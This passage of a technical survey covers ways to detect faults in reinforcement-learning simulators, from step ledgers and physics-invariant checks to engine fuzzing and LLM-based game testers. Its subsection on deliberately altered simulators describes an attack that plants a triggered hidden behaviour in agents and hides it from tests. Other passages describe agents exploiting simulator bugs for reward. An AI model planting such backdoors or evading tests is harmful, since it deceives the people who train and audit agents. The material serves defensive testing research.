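Gou and Lu tested the ledger and several other checks by injecting faults. They trained all agents with PPO, a standard training algorithm, on four simulated control tasks: Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pole upright; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and Pusher, a seven-joint arm that pushes an object to a goal.

In each faulty run, the researchers changed one kind of value in one way. They rounded observations, actions or rewards, or replaced them with zeros, the previous step's values or values from a neighbouring copy of the environment. Other faults added false episode ends, hid time limits, reported time limits as true endings or skipped steps. In total there were 21 faults between simulator and learner, or 23 on Hopper, where episodes can also end in a fall. Each fault affected a single value, 1% of the values or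 all of them, and the Pendulum runs also tested 0.1% and 10%. The researchers ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 900 runs.

People usually check that a simulator is connected correctly by seeing whether the agent learns, but this misses many faults. Testing whether the reward rose by a minimum amount caught at most one run in ten at the lower doses (Section 1). Even when every value was wrong, it caught only 33 to 48% of runs, depending on the task. On Pendulum, agents passed although every observation they received was one step out of date.

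A stricter test compared each run's final reward with those of ten correct runs and raised an alarm if the reward was more than three standard deviations from their average. It caught at most 21% of runs unless every value was wrong, because ordinary variation between runs hid the effect of the errors. On HalfCheetah, a single wrong value typically moved the final reward by 85 points, while the standard deviation across correct runs with different seeds was 146.

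Gou and Lu ran every final policy for 50 episodes in a fresh, correct environment to check whether the rewards logged during training had made the policies look better than they were. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both tests, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the correct runs. Another 106 runs produced clearly worse policies, and all had already failed at least one of the two tests. The learning curve was therefore a fairly good guide to whether the policy had suffered, but a poor way to detect faults.

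Gou and Lu kept step ledgers in 585 faulty runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher. The ledgers detected the fault and identified the first wrong value in every run, and they raised no alarm in 81 runs without a fault at the link. Perfect detection is expected, because Gou and Lu define a fault at the link as a difference between what the two sides sent and received. The experiments are more useful for showing that the method is practical. It lengthened training on Pendulum by a median of only 3%, and it also worked with the simulator on a laptop and the training program on a workstation. The records, however, took up about 150 MB per run on Hopper.

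An alternative is to repeat a run with the same seed and compare the final policies byte for byte. This comparison also caught nearly every fault, but it doesn't show where the fault is, and it fails across machines because tiny differences in arithmetic change the result. It also missed 12 runs on Hopper in which the link had altered the last observation of an episode that ended in a fall. The wrong observation had no effect in these runs because the formula in Section 1 ignores the estimated value of the final situation after a true ending. The ledger correctly reported these faults, since another training program might use that observation.

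### Faults in real libraries

Gou and Lu also collected real faults of these kinds, some from their own tests and others from public bug reports. Many involve several agents or the end of an episode. One version of RLlib, a training library, gave agents with no previous observation a reward of 0 instead of the reward they had earned. A wrapper for StarCraft battles kept passing empty steps from dead agents to the training program as if they were real experience. SuperSuit, a library for adapting environments, overwrote the last observation of an episode with information from the next one.

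Episode ends cause so much trouble partly because programs run many copies of an environment in parallel, and the copies finish at different times. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes two ways for Gymnasium to restart a finished copy automatically. In next-step mode, the copy returns its final observation and restarts on the following step. In same-step mode, it restarts at once, returns the first observation of the new episode, and stores the final observation in a separate field. A training program written for one mode can misread data from the other. For example, if an episode ended only because it reached its time limit, the program needs the value of the final state. *The Value of Autoresetting*, by pseudo-rnd-thoughts, explains that using the ordinary observation in same-step mode gives the program the value of the new episode's first state instead.

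The Gymnasium 1.3 fault from Section 1 occurred in same-step mode. Gou and Lu exposed it with a tiny environment that gives 1 point on the first step, 2 on the second and so on, and ends after the fifth, so each episode should total 15 points. They ran two copies for three episodes each. Gymnasium's statistics were correct for the first episode of each copy, but showed 14 points and four steps for the other four episodes. Giving every step a different reward was a good idea, because the missing point shows that the counter lost the first step. Version 1.4 fixed the fault.

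The step ledger would not have caught this fault, because the rewards had crossed the link correctly before the counter dropped them. Gou and Lu therefore recommend also recording each episode's length and total reward on the environment's side and comparing these with the training program's log. In their experiment, this comparison caught every fault they planted in the log. A similar record on the training program's side missed all the faults at the link because it used values that were already wrong.

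### How much these faults matter

The experiment is arguably reassuring, because most faults left the policy about as good as before. The five bad policies that passed both tests may have been bad only by chance, since the researchers had few correct runs to compare them with. Someone who only wants a working controller could reasonably watch the learning curve, test the final policy in a correct environment and accept the remaining risk.

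The faults are more serious for research. In 888 of the 900 runs, the final policy differed from the one the same seed produced without the fault, and faults in rewards or logs also changed the reported scores. When the link replaced every reward on Pendulum with 0, the log showed 0 throughout, which is the best possible score on that task. The policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. If a subtler fault of this kind affects only one of two methods being compared, researchers may mistake the difference for a real advantage.

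The reassuring reading also depends on the tasks. All four give a reward at every step, so one wrong reward among many thousands has little influence, but a software task may give only one reward per rollout. Suppose an agent solves such a task in all eight attempts, but the connection to the test machine fails once and the system records a 0. That correct solution gets an advantage of −2.65 under the GRPO formula in Section 2, and training makes the agent less likely to produce it again. *Avalon-M1* recommends retrying or discarding lost sessions because training treats a false zero as a real result.

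The planted faults also occurred at steps the researchers had chosen beforehand, so the agents could not learn to trigger them. Real faults can depend on what the agent does. For example, the Tianshou fault from Section 1 always affected rewards earned during the opponent's moves, so the agent would systematically learn to undervalue whatever earned them. The experiment's low rate of harm may not apply to faults like that, and a ledger adds so little overhead that it is worth keeping wherever the simulator and training program run separately.

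Comparing the simulator's records with the learner's does not detect faults inside the simulator. If a bug makes one of a walking robot's feet slippery, the simulator reports the resulting motion, the training program receives the same report, and the two records agree at every step.

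## Testing simulated motion against the laws of physics

A fault in a simulator can make the simulated motion violate the laws of physics, and a program can check for such violations. An invariant is a relation that must hold at every step of a correct simulation, such as the constant energy of the frictionless pendulum in Section 1. Even a very simple simulation can break an invariant.

### How a simulated spring gains energy

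Imagine a mass that slides back and forth on a frictionless spring. At position x, the spring accelerates the mass by −ω²x, where ω depends on the spring's stiffness and the mass. The simplest way to simulate this is the explicit Euler method, which computes the new position x′ and velocity v′ entirely from the old ones:

x′ = x + v dt

v′ = v − ω²x dt

Here dt is the length of a time step. The energy per kilogram is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². If we insert the new values and multiply out, the terms that contain xv cancel, which leaves

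E′ = (1 + (ω dt)²) E.

The factor is above 1 for every step size, so the simulated spring always gains energy. With ω = 2 and dt = 0.05, it gains 1% per step. If the mass starts at rest at x = 1, its energy is 2. After one step it has not moved but has a velocity of −0.2, so its energy is 2.02. After 100 steps, or five simulated seconds, its energy is 2.7 times its initial value.

An agent could exploit this energy. Suppose it earns a reward for throwing a ball as high as possible with a spring-loaded arm. On a real machine, letting the arm swing before the throw gains nothing. In this simulator, letting it swing for five seconds makes the ball fly 2.7 times as high, and ten seconds makes it fly more than seven times as high, so training would reinforce the waiting. Sims warned about this kind of energy leak in 1994.

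Smaller steps slow the energy growth but do not stop it. With half the step size, the energy still increases by a factor of 1.65 in five seconds. The symplectic Euler method works better. It computes the new velocity first and then uses it to compute the new position. The energy then varies by about 5% in either direction but does not keep growing.

These swings make it harder to write a good energy check. A check that allows a 1% change would reject the symplectic method, which many engineers would consider good enough. A check that allows 6% passes the symplectic method and rejects explicit Euler at the sixth step. To choose the tolerance, the tester has to know how much the energy varies under an acceptable method.

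The source of the check's constants also matters. The simulator in Section 1, which has half the correct gravity, passes an energy check that uses the simulator's own value for gravity. If the check uses the specified value of 9.8 m/s², an object that falls one metre should gain 9.8 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram. In the faulty simulator it gains 4.9, so the total energy appears to fall and the check fails.

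### Fuzzing physics engines

A fixed test such as the spring covers only situations that its author thought of. Fuzzing automatically generates thousands of inputs and looks for ones that make a program fail. In 2023, *PHYFU* introduced the first systematic fuzzing tool for modern physics engines. The tool, PhyFu, tests engines that compute gradients as well as motion. It relies on the fact that, in motion without friction or chaos, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state under the same outside forces.

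A single test works as follows:

1. PhyFu takes a physically possible starting state, called a seed, and simulates it under random forces.
2. It changes the starting state slightly, simulates it again under the same forces and measures the distance between the two final states.
3. It uses the engine's gradients to adjust the change, over and over, so that the final states move closer together.
4. If the final states stay apart, PhyFu reports that the gradients are wrong. This is the backward oracle.
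5. If the final states meet although the starting states still differ, PhyFu reports that the simulated motion is wrong. This is the forward oracle.

For example, PhyFu might raise a ball's starting position by 10 cm. Correct gradients show that lowering it will bring the final positions together, so the 10 cm difference shrinks to zero. Gradients with the wrong sign would make the difference grow.

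When the researchers chose a robot arm's joint angles at random, over 70% of the states were impossible, for instance because the hand was inside a hard surface. Google's Brax engine simulated an arm with its hand below the ground without any warning. To find valid seeds, PhyFu therefore starts from a state that a person has checked, runs the engine with varying forces and collects the resulting states. Some of these may still be impossible if the engine is faulty, but then the fault itself produced them.

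Simulation is slow, so PhyFu also prioritises the seeds farthest from those that have already passed. This increased the number of errors found by at least 13% in every setting, typically by 30 to 40%, and added less than three hours to 192 hours of testing.

The researchers tested Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi and Stanford's Nimble. Each engine simulated bouncing balls and one scene of its own, such as a factory robot arm or a soft object that hops. The researchers ran 10,000 inputs in each of these eight settings. Between 427 and 1,183 inputs per setting triggered an error, 5,932 in total.

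One bug can affect many inputs, so the engines did not necessarily have 5,932 bugs. By publication, the researchers and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs and fixed two. The researchers had to set PhyFu's thresholds by hand. They counted 341 of the reported inputs as possible false alarms because these showed no obvious error.

Some of the bugs could clearly mislead an agent. When several objects collided at once in Nimble, the engine applied the force of each collision twice. In such a collision, a ball that hit a wall at 3 metres per second would bounce back at 9 instead of 3. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, like the engine in Section 1 that let a ball through a wall. A user had already complained that this fault caused poor training results, and Brax's developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

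Other errors affect only the gradients, which PPO and GRPO do not use. For the balls in Brax, 669 inputs produced gradients that pointed in the wrong direction, while 145 produced wrong positions.

PhyFu's assumptions also exclude much of robotics. With friction, two boxes that start in different places can slide to a stop in the same place, so the forward oracle would report a bug in a correct engine. *PHYFU* defends assuming no friction by noting that many users set it to zero, but a robot cannot walk without friction. Chaos is a problem even for bouncing balls if the simulation runs long enough, because each collision magnifies small differences. Li and colleagues add that this kind of fuzzing struggles with failures that arise when an application, its physics engine and its users interact.

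### Comparing runs and comparing engines

PhyFu compares two runs of the same engine. The rotated scene in Section 1 was a simpler test of this kind. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, in which a known change to the input should have a predictable effect on the output. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* checks each such relation between input and output within an explicit tolerance.

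Metamorphic tests can find faults that break no law of motion. If a tester swaps a walking robot's left and right legs, along with their commands, the new motion should be a mirror image of the old one. The robot in Section 1 with unequal friction under its feet would fail this test but pass a check of Newton's laws. The explicit Euler spring would pass a mirror test, because the original and the mirrored spring gain the same amount of energy, so a tester needs both kinds of check.

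Another approach, differential testing, runs the same scene in two different engines. *PHYFU* rejects it because engines use different models of how materials deform and different methods of advancing time. For the spring, explicit Euler adds energy, symplectic Euler roughly preserves it, and a third variant, implicit Euler, removes it. Three engines could therefore disagree about the same spring without any programming mistake, and the disagreement alone would not show which engine is closest to a real spring.

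Simulated motion can be checked against an exact mathematical solution, but only simple scenes have one. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) provides seven tests with exact solutions, covering four kinds of rigid-body behaviour, and uses them to compare MuJoCo with two methods that build objects from particles. The researchers ran MuJoCo's solver for 50 iterations per step because it did not converge with fewer. A developer who runs MuJoCo with fewer iterations to save time may get less accurate physics than these test results suggest.

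### Finding the broken law and the wrong constant

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) presents a method that tries to identify both which physical law a simulator breaks and which constant is incorrect. This is more useful than only detecting that a fault exists.

The main test case was Acrobot, a pendulum made of two links with a motor at the joint between them. The agent sees six numbers, which are the cosine and sine of two angles and two angular speeds. These numbers must satisfy three relations. For each angle, cos² + sin² = 1, and when the motor is off, the energy stays constant. All three relations are polynomials, meaning sums of products of the observed numbers. In another task, Reacher, a two-joint arm moves its fingertip to a target, and the fingertip's position must agree with the joint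 angles and the lengths of the links.

In the method's first stage, screening, a program records motion from a trusted simulator and from the one under test, and measures how badly each relation fails in each. A statistical test then identifies the relations that fail more in the simulator under test. If that simulator reports two observations in the wrong order, cos² + sin² no longer equals 1. If a link has the wrong mass, the angles still satisfy their relations, but the energy computed with the specified mass is no longer constant.

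Screening cannot identify which constant is wrong, since a wrong mass and a wrong length both break the energy relation. The next stage, attribution, works because a simulator with a wrong mass still conserves energy according to its own incorrect formula. The program searches the recorded motion for a formula whose value stays constant. For an object falling in a simulator with half the correct gravity, it would find ½v² + 4.9h, where h is the height. The correct formula is ½v² + gh, so the simulator must be using g = 4.9.

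Acrobot's energy formula has eight terms and depends on several masses, lengths and other constants. The program therefore varies one constant at a time and checks which one explains the formula it found. It can also find that the simulator matches its specification, or that no single wrong constant explains the motion.

The researchers planted 15 faults in their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher:

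| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | 7 | The second link has a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0 |
| Wrong equations of motion | 2 | One term is missing |
| Inaccurate time-stepping | 2 | Explicit Euler replaces a more accurate method |
| Wrong observation | 4 | Two of the reported numbers have swapped places |

Without measurement noise, screening detected all 15 faults, identified exactly which relations each one broke, and reported no faults in two correct simulators. Attribution identified the incorrect constant in all seven cases where there was one. In seven other cases, it correctly identified no constant as the cause. It did not apply to the last fault, which broke a relation that contains no constants.

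Noise hurts attribution much more than screening. With noise of 0.001 in the observations, screening still identified the broken relations for 12 of the 15 faults, but attribution found only two of the seven wrong constants. Both were link lengths in Reacher, which the program can work out from single poses. For Acrobot it has to detect small changes in energy over time, and noise of just 0.00001 was enough to hide them. Attribution is therefore suitable for comparing simulators, which can produce noise-free data, but not for analysing recordings from real robots. (Fitting a simulator's constants to real measurements requires other methods, which a later section covers.)

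Most of the benefit seems to come from writing down the right relations, not from the advanced algebra in the paper's title. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael applied a standard statistical test to the same measurements of how badly each relation failed, and it identified the broken relations for 14 of the 15 faults. Developers who know the relations for their simulator could therefore get much of the benefit with ordinary tools. If they only want to know whether two simulators differ, they can start both from identical states and compare the observations directly. This comparison detected all 15 faults, even with noise, but it does not show which law failed.

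The training curve would be a poor substitute for any of these tests. In another experiment, the researchers gave agents learning Acrobot an extra reward based on an energy formula. When the formula used twice the correct mass for one link, the agents learned about as fast as with the correct formula.

A motor adds energy, so the energy check has to compare the change in energy with the work done by the motor minus the energy lost to friction. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tried this on an Acrobot with friction in its joints, and estimated the friction to within 0.33% in 14 of 15 configurations. For each step, they averaged the motor's power and the friction losses at the beginning and the end. When they used only the values at the beginning, the method produced a clear result in just two configurations.

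### Why Acrobot's step size hides errors

The experiments on planted faults used steps of 0.005 seconds, while Gymnasium's Acrobot uses steps of 0.2 seconds. Gymnasium's Acrobot advances time by a much better method than explicit Euler, but such long steps still make the energy of a correct Acrobot drift by 0.36% over 100 seconds.

This drift masks the effect of wrong constants. With short steps, raising the second link's mass by 30% made the energy relation fail about two billion times as badly as in the correct simulator. With Gymnasium's long steps, it failed only 3.3 times as badly. With eight recordings from each simulator, this difference was not statistically significant at the researchers' 1% threshold (p = 0.017). None of the errors they tried in this mass or in the first link's length, up to 30%, was significant. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the drift was about 850 times smaller,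 and screening could detect an error of 0.1%.

The long steps make the energy check far less sensitive, though more recordings might still have made the 30% error significant. A tester who can change the step size should shorten it for the test, even if agents will train with the longer one. The drift probably does not help an agent much, since the motor can supply far more energy.

### An audit of 350 pairs of releases

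Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also looked for physics changes between published versions of Gymnasium, its predecessor Gym and the MuJoCo engine. They compared 350 pairs of releases across 11 environments. Each pair started from identical states and received identical actions, so if the physics code had not changed, the results should have matched exactly or almost exactly.

They found no change in the physics. All 275 pairs for simple tasks such as Acrobot and CartPole gave identical results. In most of the 75 MuJoCo pairs, the results differed by less than 0.00000000000001, as one would expect if a new version of the engine added the same numbers in a different order.

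In thirteen pairs, all involving a cart that balances two linked poles, a rounding difference grew until it looked like a change in the physics. The observations differed by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ on the first step, but the system is chaotic, so the difference grew tenfold every 32 to 42 steps, and some observations eventually differed by as much as 10. A tester who compared only the final states would have wrongly reported a change in the physics. Comparing the first step avoids this error because the rounding difference has not yet grown.

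The audit found an inconsistency in Reacher. The simulator reports the joint angles from the end of a step but the fingertip's position from slightly earlier, so the two do not quite match. The mismatch is only about six billionths, too small to affect training, and one extra function call removes it. The mismatch was noticeable because the relation between the angles and the fingertip was off by far more than cos² + sin² = 1 was in the same observation.

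The lack of physics changes is less reassuring than the number of pairs suggests, because the audit never compared different versions of an environment, and Gymnasium normally assigns a new version number when an environment's behaviour changes. The audit also left out Pusher, the pushing task from Section 3. According to Gymnasium's documentation, version 5 of Pusher raised the object's density "to be higher than air". Comparing versions 4 and 5 directly would reveal this change, but the tester would need an older version of MuJoCo, since Gymnasium's Pusher-v4 raises an error under MuJoCo 3 or later, according to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*.

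A check of physical laws alone would probably have missed the fault in Pusher, because an object lighter than air can still move exactly as the laws of motion require for its mass. Someone would have had to check whether the object's density was plausible.

### Checking contacts

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's method does not cover contact-rich locomotion, such as walking and running. A walking robot's motors add energy, its joints remove it, and its momentum changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. Gymnasium also reports joint angles directly instead of their sines and cosines, so even the energy of an unpowered robot would not be a polynomial in the observations. When tested on the walking robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, the method correctly found no invariants. This is a serious limitation because many exploits depend on contact, including the box surfing and the ramp pushed through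 a wall in the hide-and-seek experiment.

Simulated motion can also be tested against a weaker law, that an object should not leave a contact faster than the robot or gravity could make it move. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimuGuard, a tool based on this law. SimuGuard looks for objects whose speed jumps just after they touch something, then calculates how fast gravity alone could have made them move. A fall of 5 cm, for example, produces a speed of about 1 metre per second, so SimuGuard ignores speeds below 1.5 metres per second. It also ignores an object that moves because the robot is pushing its container.

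In one test, a robot placed a 10-gram can in a basket. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 0.004-second step, while the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark counted this as a failure of the robot's policy.

Zhou and colleagues traced such cases to NVIDIA's PhysX engine. When PhysX calculates the distance between two objects, it treats very small triangles as having no area, and the basket's thin wall contained such triangles. In a typical case, PhysX calculated that the can was about 2 cm inside the wall when the two were actually 1.5 cm apart. It then removed the supposed overlap within one step, which threw the can out.

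The same fault sometimes turned a failure into a success, because a can may land back in the basket after the engine has thrown it out. On five tasks, the researchers replayed one robot-control model's recorded actions with PhysX set to separate overlapping objects more slowly. Of the 40 failures in which the engine had thrown an object, 21 became successes. Of the 19 successes with such a throw, 10 became failures. An agent trained on these tasks would therefore be wrongly rewarded for some attempts and wrongly denied a reward for others.

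Comparing engines was useful here because the researchers examined one narrow event instead of whole trajectories. They placed the can at 300 positions in its basket. PhysX, with the benchmark's settings, threw the can out of place in 91% of cases, compared with 5% for MuJoCo. When the researchers made MuJoCo remove overlaps faster, its rate rose to 42%, so the difference between the engines depended partly on their settings.

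The researchers fixed the cause by lowering the size below which PhysX ignores a triangle, as a later version of the engine does. In new runs, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts, up from 89, and the engine threw no objects. On 39 other tasks, the success rate hardly changed.

SimuGuard's alarms still need human review. On the can task, robotics engineers agreed with 37 of 40 alarms, but on two other benchmarks only 26% and 30% of the checked alarms were real. These alarms cover only objects that move too fast, so they would miss a foot with the wrong friction. A separate rule flags objects that stay attached to an open gripper. It flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes on one benchmark, and the researchers confirmed a fault in 10 of the 20 they watched. An agent trained on that benchmark might learn to carry objects without closing its gripper.

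### Simulators altered on purpose

The faults described so far were accidental, but a simulator's developer could also introduce one deliberately. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an altered simulator can plant hidden behaviour in an agent. The agent performs its task normally until it observes a particular signal, then takes an action the attacker chose. The attacker does not need to see or change the rewards. The attack worked in MuJoCo and Atari environments, and the planted behaviour also worked on a real wheeled robot.

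Checks of physical laws would probably miss such an attack. The altered simulator changes how it carries out some of the agent's actions, but not the underlying physics. The resulting motion is physically possible, so energy and momentum behave as they should. The step ledger from Section 3 would not detect the attack either, because the training program's and the simulator's records of what they sent each other would match.

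An exact comparison with a trusted release could reveal the alteration. If both simulators start from the same state and receive the same actions and random seeds, their results will eventually differ. The test must be long enough, though, because the attacker can make the changes rare. If the simulator alters one step in a thousand at random, a test of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of missing every alteration, and a test of 5,000 steps has a less than 1% chance. An attacker could also program the simulator to behave correctly whenever it detects a test.

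It would be better to record the actions during the real training run and replay them in the trusted release. The recording would include every altered step that influenced the agent. Zhou and colleagues found that exact replay works from the start of an episode, but PhysX cannot exactly restore a saved state once objects are touching. The tester should look for the first difference in each episode, because later ones may only be consequences of it.

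All of this requires a trusted release, which exists if, for example, a cloud provider has tampered with its copy of a well-known simulator. But Rathbun and colleagues mainly consider developers who build their own accurate simulator and alter it before sharing it, which leaves no clean version to compare with. A tester could still compare single steps with a different engine, or check whether the work done by the motors matches the agent's commands. Both tests would have to tolerate ordinary differences between engines and numerical methods, so a careful attacker could hide some changes within that tolerance.

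## Finding visible faults in images and recorded play

Many simulator faults are obvious to anyone who sees them, such as a car hanging in the air, a character walking through a wall, or the camera picture turning to noise. To catch such a fault automatically, one program has to bring the simulator into the state where the fault appears, and another has to recognise that something is wrong. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that developers can train the two separately. Most of the research comes from game companies, which otherwise pay people to play unfinished games and look for bugs.

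### Agents that explore

Older automatic testers are scripted characters that follow a navigation mesh, a map of walkable routes. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) at the game company Electronic Arts built a small 3D course in which one wall had no collision mesh, the shape an engine uses to compute contact. The scripted character followed its map around the wall and missed the fault. An agent trained with PPO and rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to walk straight through the wall.

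A second course had five places where a player would get stuck. The researchers plotted where agents were standing when their episodes timed out, and the plot showed all five without any image analysis.

As training went on, the agents stopped wandering over the whole map and kept to the shortest route, so a tester who watches only the finished agent will miss faults elsewhere. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) addresses this by rewarding agents for seeking out new situations. An earlier system, Wuji (2019), rewarded both exploration and progress in the game. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Wuji found three new bugs that developers confirmed, using four fixed rules based on 1,349 real bugs to recognise them.

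Playing at random is much less effective. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) planted two performance bugs in the pole-balancing task CartPole. Its agent triggered at least one of them in a median of 984 out of 1,000 episodes, while a random agent rarely triggered either.

An agent that finds one good exploit usually stops looking for others. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Twenty separate training runs produced only two ways of scoring. The researchers then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for repeating an earlier agent's goal, meaning the same type of shot taken within two metres of the earlier one. When they first showed the results to the game's developers, six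 of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. Ten rounds of training took 14 hours on one computer.

Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers had not expected. Their program did not record these strategies at first because it stored only shots.

With this method, people still have to decide which strategies are exploits and which are good hockey, and confirm that a repair worked. If an exploit doesn't reappear in a new training run after a repair, the agents may just have found another strategy. Rerunning the old agent is also inconclusive, because a small change in the goalie's behaviour can make that agent fail even if the exploit still works for a human player.

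### Language models as testers

Language models can test a game without being trained on it. In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a tester called TITAN on OpenAI's GPT-4o and tried it on 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games. If 20 consecutive actions bring no progress, TITAN reviews its actions, tries another approach and eventually reports a possible bug. It also reports crashes and actions that take unusually long. TITAN found 15 bugs, compared with 9 for the researchers' own version of Wuji. Professional testers completed every task but found fewer bugs than TITAN, partly because they concentrated on finishing.

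Four of the bugs TITAN found were new to the developers. In one, a missing file kept collision data from loading, so the character could pass through walls and floors. In another, a task that required six kills sometimes counted as complete after five. In a training environment, a bug like the second would reward an agent for an unfinished task. About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false, mostly because its simplified description of the game left out something relevant.

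Newer models do well at this. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, describe testing agents built at Riot Games from commercially available models. They prepared 48 quests in an unpublished game, each in a clean version and a version with one planted bug, and told the agents only to complete the quest and report problems. Another model then checked each report against the game's code and the list of planted bugs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs. Astra also found 11 unplanted bugs, and the checking model confirmed 66 of Astra's 67 reports.

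Such scores depend heavily on the game and the bugs. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tests models on 124 bugs in 30 games. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48% of the bugs.

Maniar and Banatt also convert a successful playthrough into a script that developers can replay after every change without calling a language model. One script completes the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Replaying a script can show that a quest still works, but not that an exploit has been fixed.

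An agent that tries to complete quests mainly finds faults that obstruct honest play. An agent that tries to score as highly as possible, like those in the hockey experiment, finds faults that pay. Developers of training environments need both. The explorer should also be about as capable as the agent that will train there. The NetHack loophole in Section 2 went unnoticed until a better explorer came along. (Searching software tasks for exploits raises further problems, which the next section covers.)

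### Can a model see that physics has gone wrong?

After play is recorded, a program has to judge the recording. Li and colleagues tested this step with PhysiXFails, a collection of 1,000 short game clips, mostly from YouTube. Half of the clips show a physics failure, and the rest show normal motion. The researchers sorted the failures into 17 kinds. Violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering over a street, made up 40%, and objects passing through one another made up 13%. In one clip, a person drives a kayak forward by running inside it, much like the box surfing in the hide-and-seek experiment.

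The table gives results for four of the methods they tried. The last column follows from their published scores.

| Method | Accuracy | Faulty clips flagged | Normal clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIST, a general detector of unusual events in video | 56.7% | 97% | 83% |
| PhyGenEval, designed to check physical common sense | 67.0% | 72% | 38% |
| Gemini, asked whether the clip follows the laws of physics | 56.8% | 22% | 8% |
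| Gemini, asked to rate how natural the motion looks | 69.2% | 62% | 24% |

The best accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the question almost tripled the share of faulty clips that Gemini caught, but it also tripled the false alarms.

False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, because real recordings contain far fewer faults. If 100 of 10,000 clips were faulty, the best method would flag 62 of the faulty clips and about 2,360 normal ones, so only one alarm in 39 would be real.

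A developer who knows only that a clip looks wrong still has to work out whether to examine gravity, collisions or the animation. Li and colleagues scored naming a failure separately from detecting it, and Gemini reached 89.5% on naming when it could write its own physical rules for a clip and check for violations. This is surprisingly high, since a model can hardly name a failure it has not detected. The two tests used different prompts, so the gap between the detection and naming scores probably shows that the prompt matters a great deal, not that naming is easier. The researchers conclude that the methods generally cannot explain which law a clip breaks and how.

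The best detection score came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how well models from late 2026 can detect visible faults. The Riot Games results are also weak evidence of this, because those agents mostly read the game's internal state and looked at screenshots only when they needed to.

Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, ran a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, on ordinary test recordings from Electronic Arts. The 41 hours of video contained 4.3 million frames, from which a program selected 19,738 that showed a major visual change. The model flagged 2,002 of these, and about half of the flags were correct. That makes it useful to a company that otherwise leaves most such footage unwatched.

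The result is weaker evidence that the method finds bad physics. In a sample of 1,000 detections, 47% were on-screen error messages, which ordinary text recognition could have read, and only 3.1% concerned physics or collisions. The model was also given only one frame at a time, and a single frame of a box in mid-air does not show whether the box is falling or floating.

### When the camera fails

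Sometimes a simulator computes motion correctly but renders it wrongly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, found such a fault in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks for robots. They were testing whether Cosmos Policy, a model that controls a robot from camera images, does better with more computation before each action. In some episodes the camera images turned into a mosaic of nine small tiles, froze, or became noise. The robot and the objects were still where they should have been, and the program reported no error.

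The researchers traced the fault to how the simulator restarts. It creates a new simulation before fully removing the old one. When the program later clears the old one from memory, it can destroy the memory area where the new one draws its images.

They confirmed this with a test. Before the renderer draws each image, a program fills the drawing area with a marker pattern, which a working renderer paints over. If most of the pattern remains, the image is bad. The test needs no model and no knowledge of what the scene should look like. The checks in the previous two sections would have missed the fault, because the simulator and the policy would both have recorded the same mosaic, and the motion obeyed the laws of physics.

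The fault had little effect on the results of the standard evaluation, where it affected 8 of 1,200 episodes. The researchers ran 200 episodes on the four affected tasks with and without their repair, and successes rose from 102 to 105. All three extra successes were in episodes with corrupted images, and the 192 unaffected episodes ended the same way both times. The published success rate of 67.1% was therefore too low by an estimated quarter of a percentage point.

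The fault was much more common when the model planned ahead by predicting and scoring the results of its actions. It spoiled up to 65% of episodes in one demanding configuration. Anyone comparing that configuration with the standard one could have concluded that planning harms the robot's performance, even though the robot often could not see. The repair removed the corruption, but on clean data, choosing actions by the model's own scores was still 1.66 percentage points worse than choosing at random.

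Liu and colleagues studied only evaluation. Such a fault could do more damage in training, because the agent would receive rewards for a scene that its images did not show. If the corruption became more frequent as the computation grew, the agent might also learn from mostly bad images in the most expensive runs.

### Strange physics that is intended

A flying boat is a bug in a sailing simulator but may be normal in a fantasy game. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Human: Fall Flat, a game whose characters are deliberately floppy. A model reported twisted limbs and brief floating as glitches but missed the real one, a crane whose parts moved erratically and vanished.

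Their remedy has two main parts. The program first summarises the whole video, so it can compare a suspicious moment with what is normal in that game. Then, in a debate, one instance of the model argues that the moment is a glitch, a second looks for an innocent explanation, and a third decides. With a small open model, precision was 34.6% with both parts, 30.7% without the summary and 28.9% without the debate. These figures also depend on how closely the model's descriptions matched the correct ones. The models in this study were small or dated mostly from 2024, so the improvement from each part is more informative than the scores.

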